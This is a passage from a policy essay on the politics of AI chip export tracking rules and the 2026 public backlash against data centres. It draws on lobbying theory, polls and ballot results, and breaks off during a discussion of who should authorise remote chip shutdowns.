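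Suppose a tracking rule would cost chip designers $1 billion, and a company with 80 per cent of the market would bear $800 million of it. A $10 million lobbying campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of defeating the rule by more than 1.25 percentage points. If the rule were worth $10 billion to the public, ten times its cost to the industry, that would come to about $38 for each of roughly 265 million American adults, too little for any of them to hire a lobbyist.

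These numbers are invented, but Nvidia's campaign for chip sales to China cost $10 million, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Its sources said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department licenses chip exports. At 2025 prices, $10 million would have bought about 320 H100s.

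James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether a few people or a great many receive the benefits and bear the costs. Here is how four chip policies might fit:

| | A few bear the costs | Many share the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A few benefit** | Interest-group politics: making foreign toolmakers follow American export rules | Client politics: letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China |
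| **Many benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics: the Chip Security Act | Majoritarian politics: a larger budget for export inspectors |

Wilson expected entrepreneurial measures to struggle, because the companies that would pay for them have a strong reason to fight them and the beneficiaries barely notice. Such measures pass when someone takes up the cause and gets the public to care, often with the help of a scandal. His example was Ralph Nader, a campaigner who attacked the car industry's safety record. In 1966 General Motors admitted hiring detectives to investigate Nader, and Congress passed a car safety law the same year.

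### How the Chip Security Act became easier to live with

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. The table compares the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as first introduced, with three later versions to show what changed while few people were watching.

| | May 2025 | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
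|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms due | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Periodic audits can be enough | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Required | Required | Optional | Optional |

Rehman assumed that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, was mainly responsible for the longer deadlines. That's plausible, but the first deadline had already doubled in a marked-up draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) dated 15 July 2025, more than seven months before the association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). The association may have lobbied privately before then, but the drafts don't show who requested the changes.

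The July draft contained several other changes that chip companies would welcome. It said the bill shouldn't be read as telling Commerce to require a kill switch or a location check built into the hardware, and it exempted factories that make chips designed by other companies. A careful drafter might have made the same changes without lobbying, because foreign customers would be reluctant to buy a chip that Washington could turn off.

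Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor, offered the fourth version for inclusion in the annual defence bill. This version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), makes the reporting requirement optional. The March text called for a final rule "that includes" the requirement, but the June text changed this to "may include". Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness.

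The amendment is stricter in other respects. Commerce could demand records from anyone involved in designing, making or selling the chips, whereas the original bill covered only holders of export licences. To use the waiver, Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. So the sponsors kept real enforcement power but left Commerce to decide how much of it to use. Companies can keep lobbying Commerce long after Congress has finished with the bill.

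Legislators also had little independent information about what the bill would cost companies. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce would need ten more staff, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It puts companies' spending on supplying information below $214 million a year, the threshold at which Congress treats a burden on business as large. Because nobody has a right to an export licence, the estimate excludes the cost of meeting new licence conditions, which was most of the cost the industry was complaining about.

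### What Nvidia said in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, said in a statement on 3 March 2026 that it couldn't support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, described Nvidia's own view differently in comments that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", and that the company "never put anything in writing". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

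Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed his account. The two statements could also both be true. Nvidia might be able to track its own chips while a smaller company would struggle, and a method that works in a demonstration might fail in thousands of data centres, some of which have no internet connection.

But other evidence makes Foster's account credible. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips for security. The association's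 warning was a reasonable argument for testing the technology first, but a much weaker one for rejecting the bill.

A legislator could have used Nvidia's assurance to answer the association in March, before the committee voted. The public learned of it eight months later. Culpepper would expect this on a quiet issue. The company that knew most about feasibility discussed it with a few lawmakers, while its trade association argued in public.

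### Inside the defence bill

Power over policy includes deciding what comes up for a vote. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued this in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), a reply to researchers who had measured power by who won public disputes. In their simplest example, a professor decides to attack a university policy at a faculty meeting but says nothing once there. The minutes record no disagreement, but the policy's defenders may still be powerful if the professor kept quiet because of them.

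Congress has many ways to avoid public debate. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. In December 2025, after Nvidia lobbied against the act, congressional leaders left it out of that year's defence bill, and most members never had to say whether they agreed with that decision.

The Chip Security Act got further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, although Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. In July, lawmakers moved to add it, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act to the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the Chinese government's angry response.

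Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by late September, Nvidia and its rival AMD were asking the Trump administration to get the chip provisions removed or softened. In November, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, called in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill without measures that might harm the AI chip industry. Calling for a "clean" bill is a clever way to oppose a popular measure, because a politician can say the measure belongs in another bill without having to defend smuggling.

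The chip measures then needed approval from one last lawmaker, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Scott approved them on 3 December. If he had said nothing, they might have disappeared again without a vote, even though the committee was unanimous.

Five days later, members received the negotiated text, which was more than 4,000 pages long. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers water projects and forests. Hardly any member will read all of it before voting, and voting against the chip provisions means voting against military funding. This arrangement helped Nvidia in 2025, because leaders could drop a measure privately, and helped the bill's supporters in 2026, because almost nobody votes down the defence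 bill over one section.

Some options disappeared earlier. The May 2025 bill directed Commerce to study ways to verify chips' workloads and to alter how smuggled chips work. The June 2026 amendment mentions neither. It also includes a disclaimer that it does not direct Commerce to apply its rules to chips inside the United States. We can't determine from Bachrach and Baratz's theory whether someone powerful kept these subjects out or the sponsors simply thought they were bad ideas. To find out, a researcher would have to interview the drafters.

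### Think tanks, donors and election money

Policy groups, like companies, were organised. FDD Action, a national-security advocacy group, issued an *Action Alert* (2026) the day before the committee vote, urging members to support the bill. Dorsey (2026), at the conservative Heritage Foundation, made the case for it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that the bill would help American exports because governments could be more confident that chips were going to the intended buyers.

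Much of the technical evidence on location checks came from specialist institutes such as CSET and IAPS, which depend heavily on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET's launch in 2019 with a $55 million grant. It has also funded IAPS and the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation is the CAIS Action Fund. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic supports chip controls and competes with Chinese developers.

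The three organisations share funding, so a legislator who hears the same advice from all of them shouldn't treat it as three independent opinions. Shared funding doesn't make the research wrong, and anyone can check the arithmetic behind a timed signal. Heritage also supported the bill, which is more reassuring because it has different donors and different concerns.

Part of the technology industry also supported the bill to mandate location tracking for AI chips. In June 2026, six companies told congressional leaders in a letter that it would lead to "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Wilson's table is too simple here, because some companies expected to benefit from a rule that the chip lobby described as a burden.

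Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and chip export controls. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Its early advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than the act's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A campaign can therefore punish a legislator for an AI law without making the law better known.

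The money didn't produce a friendly Congress. MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America, judged that Silicon Valley's leaders badly misread the midterm elections when many of them appeared at the White House five weeks beforehand to support President Trump's AI agenda. Democrats will control both houses from January and are already investigating Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers and the licences for those sales, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

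### Did business win?

Culpepper's theory predicts that Nvidia would do well while chip policy drew little public attention and badly once it drew more.

Shepardson and Freifeld report that the three chip measures gained momentum after this news. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes lawmakers' calls for investigations of Nvidia and for oversight of the Commerce Department's export policy. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) also linked the news to the measures on the day Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire reports that Scott endorsed the measures for the first time that day. The last step fits the theory and resembles Nader's victory in 1966, when a scandal about a company's behaviour helped to pass a law on a technical subject.

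The earlier steps don't fit so well. The committee vote came seven months before the scandal, and by July lawmakers had moved to add the bills to the defence package. Smuggling was in the news in March because prosecutors had just indicted a Supermicro co-founder over diverted Nvidia chips, but few voters were following the bill. The committee still approved it over the industry's public opposition.

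Security hawks are the most likely explanation. Committee chairman Brian Mast called the Chip Security Act part of "winning the AI Arms Race" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Hawks have their own experts, access to intelligence and allies in both parties, and they don't rely on Nvidia to judge whether China is dangerous. Culpepper's takeover cases had no equivalent group. Low public attention to chip policy helps whoever is organised and well informed, and the hawks are a serious rival to business on both counts.

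Business did not necessarily lose. In January 2026, the executive branch allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China, with little public debate. The Chip Security Act gained longer deadlines, more optional provisions and a waiver. Hawks seem to have determined that there would be a tracking law, while companies had more influence over how strict it would be. The companies' influence is less certain, because this is one case and the drafts show what changed but not why.

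The public got roughly the result it had told pollsters it wanted, but did little to bring it about. Even the scandal drew more attention to the company than to the policy. In November, a person could follow the news about Huang's private life closely without learning that periodic audits might satisfy the law.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anyone who wanted to join the debate would have trouble getting the evidence. Companies keep their compute totals and training methods secret to protect themselves from competitors, and governments keep intelligence about smugglers secret to protect their sources. Epoch AI, for example, could estimate the number of smuggled chips only within a very wide range. The Commerce Department may have information that would narrow that range, but citizens can't find out whether it does.

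The bill would continue this secrecy. The June amendment allows a classified annex to each of Commerce's reports on security mechanisms. It also applies two sections of the 2018 export control law to the new rules. One protects information in licence applications from public disclosure, and the other exempts export controls from the usual rules on public comment and court review. The amendment partly makes up for this by requiring public consultation, but the secretary of commerce would decide its form.

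Few people could judge the evidence even if they had it. Foster, unusually for a member of Congress, is a physicist who has designed computer chips, so he could discuss safeguards directly with Nvidia's engineers. The amendment requires Commerce to consult companies in the supply chain, technical and legal specialists, and researchers at universities and federal centres. That list is sensible for designing a mechanism, but many of the specialists on it have worked for a chip company or hope to.

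Outside experts also need the industry's cooperation. They can show that a timed signal works on a few H100s, but only the manufacturer can put the software on every chip it sells. The CAIS Action Fund complains that trade associations want proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale" before anyone requires it, and nobody outside the industry could provide that proof.

### The case for closed doors

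There are good reasons to leave some of these decisions to specialists, which the political theorist Robert Dahl called guardianship. Officials can act faster than legislators. BIS's rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies took effect in November 2026 while the public could still comment on it, so data centres had little time to rush through new deals. The Chip Security Act was still not law 19 months after its introduction. However, officials can reverse themselves just as fast, which makes policy less consistent. Their restriction on the H20 lasted only three months.

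Secrecy is sometimes necessary for the rules to work, because smugglers could prepare for an announced inspection and developers could practise against a published classifier. That is a strong reason to withhold operational details, but it doesn't justify deciding in private whether the law should accept audits at all, or withholding what Nvidia believes its engineers can build.

Specialists are also more likely to notice when a popular idea is dangerous. For example, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who broke a mechanism for tracking every chip might learn the location of chips that the American government and military use. A public campaign against chip smuggling would probably ignore that risk. A small group of engineers could look for a design that avoids it, without having to explain the problem to every voter.

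But closed groups make technical mistakes too. In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while giving investigators a way to listen. The National Security Agency had designed it around a secret algorithm. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. The check protecting that access was only 16 bits long, so a computer could get past it in about 65,000 tries.

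Blaze found the flaw because he could test the device. Rehman, also an outsider, found the weakness in "periodic" audits because the committee had published its text. Nvidia gave Foster its assurance privately, so outsiders had nothing comparable to examine and could only weigh the congressman's recollection against a trade association's press release.

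## How data centres became an election issue

While Congress negotiated over chip tracking with little public attention, residents of small Ohio towns collected signatures to keep data centres out. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres on 3 November 2026, and in 40 of them chose to limit development. Candidates for governor and Congress also campaigned on data centres, but the rules for what happens inside the buildings played no comparable part.

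### Opinion on data centres changed, but opinion on AI didn't

In September 2025 a poll by the news site Heatmap found Americans evenly split on data centres, with 44 per cent in favour, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Awareness of data centers varies by demographic, political group* reports that in late January 2026 only 25 per cent of adults had heard or read a lot about data centres, while 50 per cent had heard a little and 25 per cent nothing. Among men, 34 per cent had heard a lot, compared with 16 per cent of women. Rural residents had heard less than city dwellers, although another Pew study found that most new data centres were going to rural areas.

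Opposition then grew quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and a similar number in June and July. The table combines results from the Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* and *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*.

| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
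| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Support them | 21% | 14% |
| Expect AI to affect the country badly over ten years | 42% | 39% |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |

Each survey has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so a change of less than about 5 points between them could be sampling error. The 12-point rise in opposition is far above that threshold, but the 3-point changes in the last two rows are below it. Support fell by 7 points and the neutral group shrank by 5, so the rise in opposition did not come only from undecided people making up their minds.

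In Annenberg's summer poll, majorities of Democrats (69 per cent), Republicans (54 per cent) and independents (53 per cent) opposed local data centres. Adults under 30 were the most opposed, at 70 per cent. Other polls found more opposition, including a Gallup survey in May that put it at seven in ten. Annenberg may have found less partly because its poll offered a neutral answer, which a quarter of respondents chose.

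### From a Wisconsin suburb to statewide pauses

On 7 April, Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb with a data-centre project that President Trump supported, voted by about two to one to restrict future projects. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the vote as the first of its kind.

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, or temporary halt, on data centres. It would have covered those above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. By June, 14 states had considered a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). After the veto, MultiState predicted that campaigners would put more effort into ballot measures over the summer.

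Attempts to pause data centre development had mixed success. Hill County, apparently the first county in Texas to pass a moratorium, withdrew it on 4 June after a lawsuit and instead gave developers a checklist of requirements (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). On the same day, New York's legislature approved a one-year halt on permits and measures to protect households (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*).

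Governor Hochul acted without that bill on 14 July, ordering her own one-year pause on large data centres, as Hughes (2026) describes in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. The state is to use the time to write rules protecting the environment and the power grid, according to the Associated Press's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Hochul had also negotiated the final text of the RAISE Act, so New York now has both a law about frontier models and a pause on the data centres that could be used to train them. The two serve different purposes, since a cluster strains the grid equally whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending videos.

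Some New York legislators want the state to go further than its data centre moratorium. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul's desk in early December.

The change in Texas was more surprising. Texas has more working data centres than any state except Virginia, and is due to get about a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Yet by late September the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits. Developers complained that his office had stopped answering their emails, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by Newsroom America.

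### What voters decided in November

Montminy counts at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres in 13 states in 2026. Of these, 24 were bans or moratoriums, 10 were advisory questions, 9 concerned a particular project and 7 set rules for approving or zoning sites. Three of the 50 were still due for a vote in December. In a September count, 31 of 38 measures had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions.

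Ohio had 21 of the 41 data centre measures decided on 3 November. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion site, residents also voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Data centres lost every vote nationwide except the one in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

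Places with angry residents are the most likely to hold such a vote, so 40 out of 41 overstates how the whole country would have voted. But several Ohio measures passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote, which is harder to dismiss than casual answers to a poll. None of the measures was statewide. Campaigners in Ohio wanted a constitutional amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts, but they didn't collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July and are now aiming for 2027.

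Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who had supported tax breaks for data centres in 2023, beat Abbott after promising an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passed protections for residents. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the next governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

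### Whether data centres decided the election

In an NBC News exit poll cited by Stanciuc, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress. But when NBC asked in October for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3 per cent chose AI data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Both results can be true, because an issue can matter a lot to voters without being the most important one. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so it can't show how many voters were thinking of data centres specifically.

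Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, concludes that they mattered a great deal, though it acknowledges that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to the difficulty of standing out when so many candidates of both parties had turned against data centres. That may be right, but campaigns already struggling might also have been more willing to try a new subject.

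Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". That number means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists other reasons for the Democratic victory, including high prices, the war in Iran and the losses a president's party usually suffers in midterm elections. Ellis County, which has the most requests for data-centre permits in Texas, voted for the Republican governor, Greg Abbott.

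CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that even most Republican voters didn't want a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. The ballot measures are therefore much better evidence of what people thought about data centres than the governors' races.

Newsweek's ratings also show that the two debates remain separate in Congress. On a scale from 1 for sceptics to 5 for boosters, Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close together on AI safety, regulation, national security and jobs. Voters could use a politician's party as a guide to their position on data centres, but would learn very little from it about their position on rules for AI models.

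### Why people opposed them

Trapnell lists worries about electricity and water use, land, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local utilities. In Monterey Park, California, 88 per cent of voters approved a permanent ban on data centres, which supporters said would protect air, drinking water, public health and utility rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

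Electricity bills were a very common worry. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a survey in which 66 per cent of people expected a data centre to raise electricity prices and 58 per cent expected more pollution. But as the title suggests, expected prices weren't the best guide to who supported or opposed a data centre. If supporters and opponents both expect higher bills, that expectation can't explain why they disagree.

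Nearly two thirds of respondents in the same survey thought a data centre would create long-term jobs, and about as many expected it to help the economy. People who fear that AI will take their job may still expect a data centre to provide some local work. Respondents preferred a data centre to a petrochemical plant, but would rather have had a car factory or a warehouse.

In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked people to explain their views on data centres in their own words. They report in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) that 28 per cent mentioned environmental harm and 15 per cent mentioned their quality of life. One person worried that a data centre would drain the region's water reserves.

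Others distrusted the companies and the politicians who had welcomed them. "The people have no say. They have no power," Hinojosa said of Texas, and proposed barring data-centre companies from using non-disclosure agreements. Texas also exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of about $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural residents resented the tax break because the people granting it were also closing their schools for lack of money.

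AI safety appears much less often among these reasons. It isn't in Trapnell's list or among the reasons campaigners gave voters in Monterey Park. It could still have motivated some people, since more than half of the Massachusetts respondents mentioned neither the environment nor their quality of life. The Annenberg surveys offer an indirect test. If fear of AI were driving the opposition, people who fear AI less should mind data centres less. Only 29 per cent of frequent AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Yet 60 per cent of frequent users opposed a local data centre, almost as many as the 64 per cent of non-users who did.

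The timing also suggests that growing pessimism about AI didn't cause the opposition to data centres, because opposition jumped while pessimism stayed flat. The two could still be connected. Some people who already disliked AI may have first heard about data centres in the spring and objected to nearby ones because of that existing dislike.

A data centre is an easy issue in Carmines and Stimson's sense because people can react to the noise or their electricity bill without studying policy, although it didn't meet their criterion of having been on the political agenda for a long time. Local law may have mattered as much as the subject. Residents can oppose a proposed data centre by attending a zoning meeting, signing a petition or voting to recall the mayor. In a city of 20,000 people such as Piqua, one vote also counts for far more than it does in a race for governor. There is no similar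 local way to oppose a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an opponent would have to persuade a state legislature or Congress.

### Two national bills

Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored two bills that could connect local anger about data centres with national rules for AI. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the first, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, in spring 2026. It calls for a "reasonable pause" in construction, according to Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*. A company facing a local pause can move its project to the next county or state. A national pause would prevent that, but it couldn't stop the company from building abroad.

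The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, applies to AI systems rather than buildings. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. To find out who was training what, the department would probably need tools such as cluster registers, workload checks and embedded evaluators. Officials don't need these tools to enforce a construction pause, because they can see whether a data centre is being built.

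The superintelligence bill addresses AI risk much more directly, but it would be far harder to enforce. An inspector would have to recognise a precursor trait in a model, perhaps before the developer had finished training it. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress. That ban would still require defining the prohibited research, which Westover and Sheffield's work on capabilities compute shows is difficult.

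Casar believes that the debate over data centres will lead to one over AI itself. After the election he called the revolt against data centres "just the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". The Massachusetts researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to take up AI regulation. There is little sign so far that voters are making this shift on their own, since demand for AI regulation didn't grow between the two Annenberg surveys. But about two thirds already wanted it, so Casar mainly needs those people to care about regulation as much as they care about a data centre near their home.

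Neither bill has become law. Democrats will control both houses from January, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Reason describes him as perhaps the only national politician who still speaks well of data centres.

### Does stopping construction govern AI?

Jacobin, a socialist magazine usually sympathetic to Sanders, calls a moratorium on AI data centres "a terrible idea". It describes the pause as a tempting shortcut that borrows the methods of neighbours who tie up unwanted projects in red tape. Supporters hope to slow AI by depriving it of energy, but Jacobin argues that this avoids the real task of building democratic oversight of AI development. It also argues that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that supporters want to stop.

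The worry about concentration is plausible. If nobody can build new data centres, existing ones become more valuable, and companies that own large clusters can charge more for access or keep the capacity for themselves. A start-up or university hoping to rent cheaper compute next year would lose more than Amazon or Microsoft.

Jacobin is also right that a construction pause doesn't reveal how companies use their chips. But the Ohio bans are closer to compute governance than they look, because the towns' 25-megawatt limit is, probably by accident, close to the power needed for a cluster that could cross the American training-compute thresholds in about three months. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to electricity, 25 megawatts would run nearly 30,000 H100-equivalents, or somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 26,000 H100s for three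 months.

But each ban covers only one town and applies equally to data centres that stream films. The bans also don't affect existing clusters such as Colossus 2, which are more than large enough for such a run.

A pause could still slow the industry if enough states joined in. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. If a company planned to quadruple its compute in a year, entirely in the United States, and lost 45 per cent of the new capacity, its compute would grow 2.65-fold instead. At that rate, it would need about five extra months to reach its original target. Under a similar calculation, Dean and Larsen's 20 per cent cap on capabilities compute would cause twice as long a delay. The five-month estimate is probably too high, because companies would move some of the projects elsewhere.

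Under a construction pause, the company would also decide how to absorb the loss. It could serve fewer customers and cancel safety experiments while protecting the research that makes its models more capable. A pause could therefore reduce what the public gets from AI without slowing the work that worries Amodei and Sanders. Dean and Larsen's plan would require the company to shift compute from capabilities research to customers and safety researchers.

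The best reply for campaigners is that a pause gives them leverage. Every month of delay hurts a developer that has ordered chips and borrowed money, so it has a reason to accept rules it would otherwise fight. Hinojosa's moratorium is meant to work this way, because it would last until the legislature passed the laws she wants. On this view, a moratorium complements Jacobin's oversight, because it is how the public gets companies to negotiate.

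There is some evidence for this. Martin (2026) reports in *Texas Used to Be ‘the Best Place’ to Build Data Centers* that opposition has forced developers to seek permission from communities, which they rarely needed to do before. Abbott's decision to halt permits within weeks of an election also suggests that public anger can move a governor who had welcomed the industry. But leverage depends on legal authority. Hill County gave up its moratorium when it faced a lawsuit, and Newsroom America notes that no single state office in Texas decides whether a project goes ahead. Hinojosa may therefore struggle to impose the promised immediate moratorium.

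New York's pause and Hinojosa's plan both focus on what a data centre does to its surroundings. The laws that would end Hinojosa's moratorium concern water, electricity, air and property rights, and she also wants companies to hire union labour. Her proposed ban on non-disclosure agreements comes closest to compute governance. Developers can use these agreements to hide which company a site is for, so a ban could give the public a little of the information a cluster register would provide, though it wouldn't show what the chips were doing. A state could demand that information too, by making a permit depend on registering the chips or allowing workload checks.

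## Ways to bring technical AI rules into public debate

Ohio's voters could ban data centres without knowing what a FLOP is. They would need more technical knowledge to judge rules about the computing done inside them, so it is fair to ask whether the public should decide those rules at all.

In *The Phantom Public* (1925), the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that nobody could have an informed opinion on every public question. He admitted that he couldn't either, though following politics was his job. He proposed a smaller role for voters, which was to back one side when insiders can't settle a dispute. Voters would choose using signs that an outsider can read, such as which side is willing to have its claims examined in public.

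This works quite well for chip tracking. A voter who can't tell whether location checks are feasible can still notice that Nvidia reportedly called them feasible in private while its trade association doubted them in public. But that helps only if voters hear about it before the vote.

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but replied that experts left in charge would lose touch with the needs they were meant to serve. In his example, the person who wears a shoe knows that it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Dewey argued that citizens had to be able to judge what other people's findings meant for their common concerns, even if they didn't carry out the investigations themselves. This required better reporting and discussion.

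The shoe comparison suits data centres, whose neighbours can hear the fans, better than it suits frontier training. Nobody feels harm from a model that hasn't yet caused an accident, so people depend on experts even to learn that they may have a problem.

Robert Dahl examined a similar case in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Americans had in practice handed decisions about nuclear war to a small group of officials and strategists. Dahl compared this to guardianship, the idea, best known from Plato, that those with superior knowledge should rule. He took the idea seriously, but argued that guardians would need moral competence as well as technical skill. They would have to know which ends were worth pursuing and want the public's good more than their own. A strategist can estimate how many people an attack would kill, but has no special authority on how many deaths a country should risk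 to protect an ally.

Dahl also distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control of it. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can still change doctors. By that standard, Congress can let the Commerce Department choose between timed signals and audits, as long as Congress can find out what the department chose and overrule it.

The opposite danger is that a majority gets too much control. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a mostly Catholic town that votes on every new building and never lets its Muslim minority build a mosque. Masley thinks some opponents of data centres similarly dismiss the many people who want AI, but accepts that the public may demand limits on grave risks, as people may object to a neighbour owning nuclear weapons. The same distinction seems sensible for compute. A dangerous training run could harm people who never agreed to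 it, so a majority has a strong claim to restrict it, but a much weaker claim to decide what anyone asks a chatbot.

### Who may switch off the chips

Engineers can test how fast a remote shut-off stops AI chips and whether an attacker could trigger it. But they have no special authority on who may order a shutdown, what evidence that should require, or how the order could be appealed.

A single official could act within minutes, but could also use the power against a political opponent's business. Requiring a judge's signature would slow the response but make the power harder to abuse. People already weigh this trade-off when they argue about search warrants.

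The evidence question looks more technical, but a short formula separates its two parts. Suppose officials think there is a probability p that a cluster is training a forbidden model. H is the harm if they leave a forbidden run going, and C is the harm if they shut down an innocent customer. A shutdown does less harm on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

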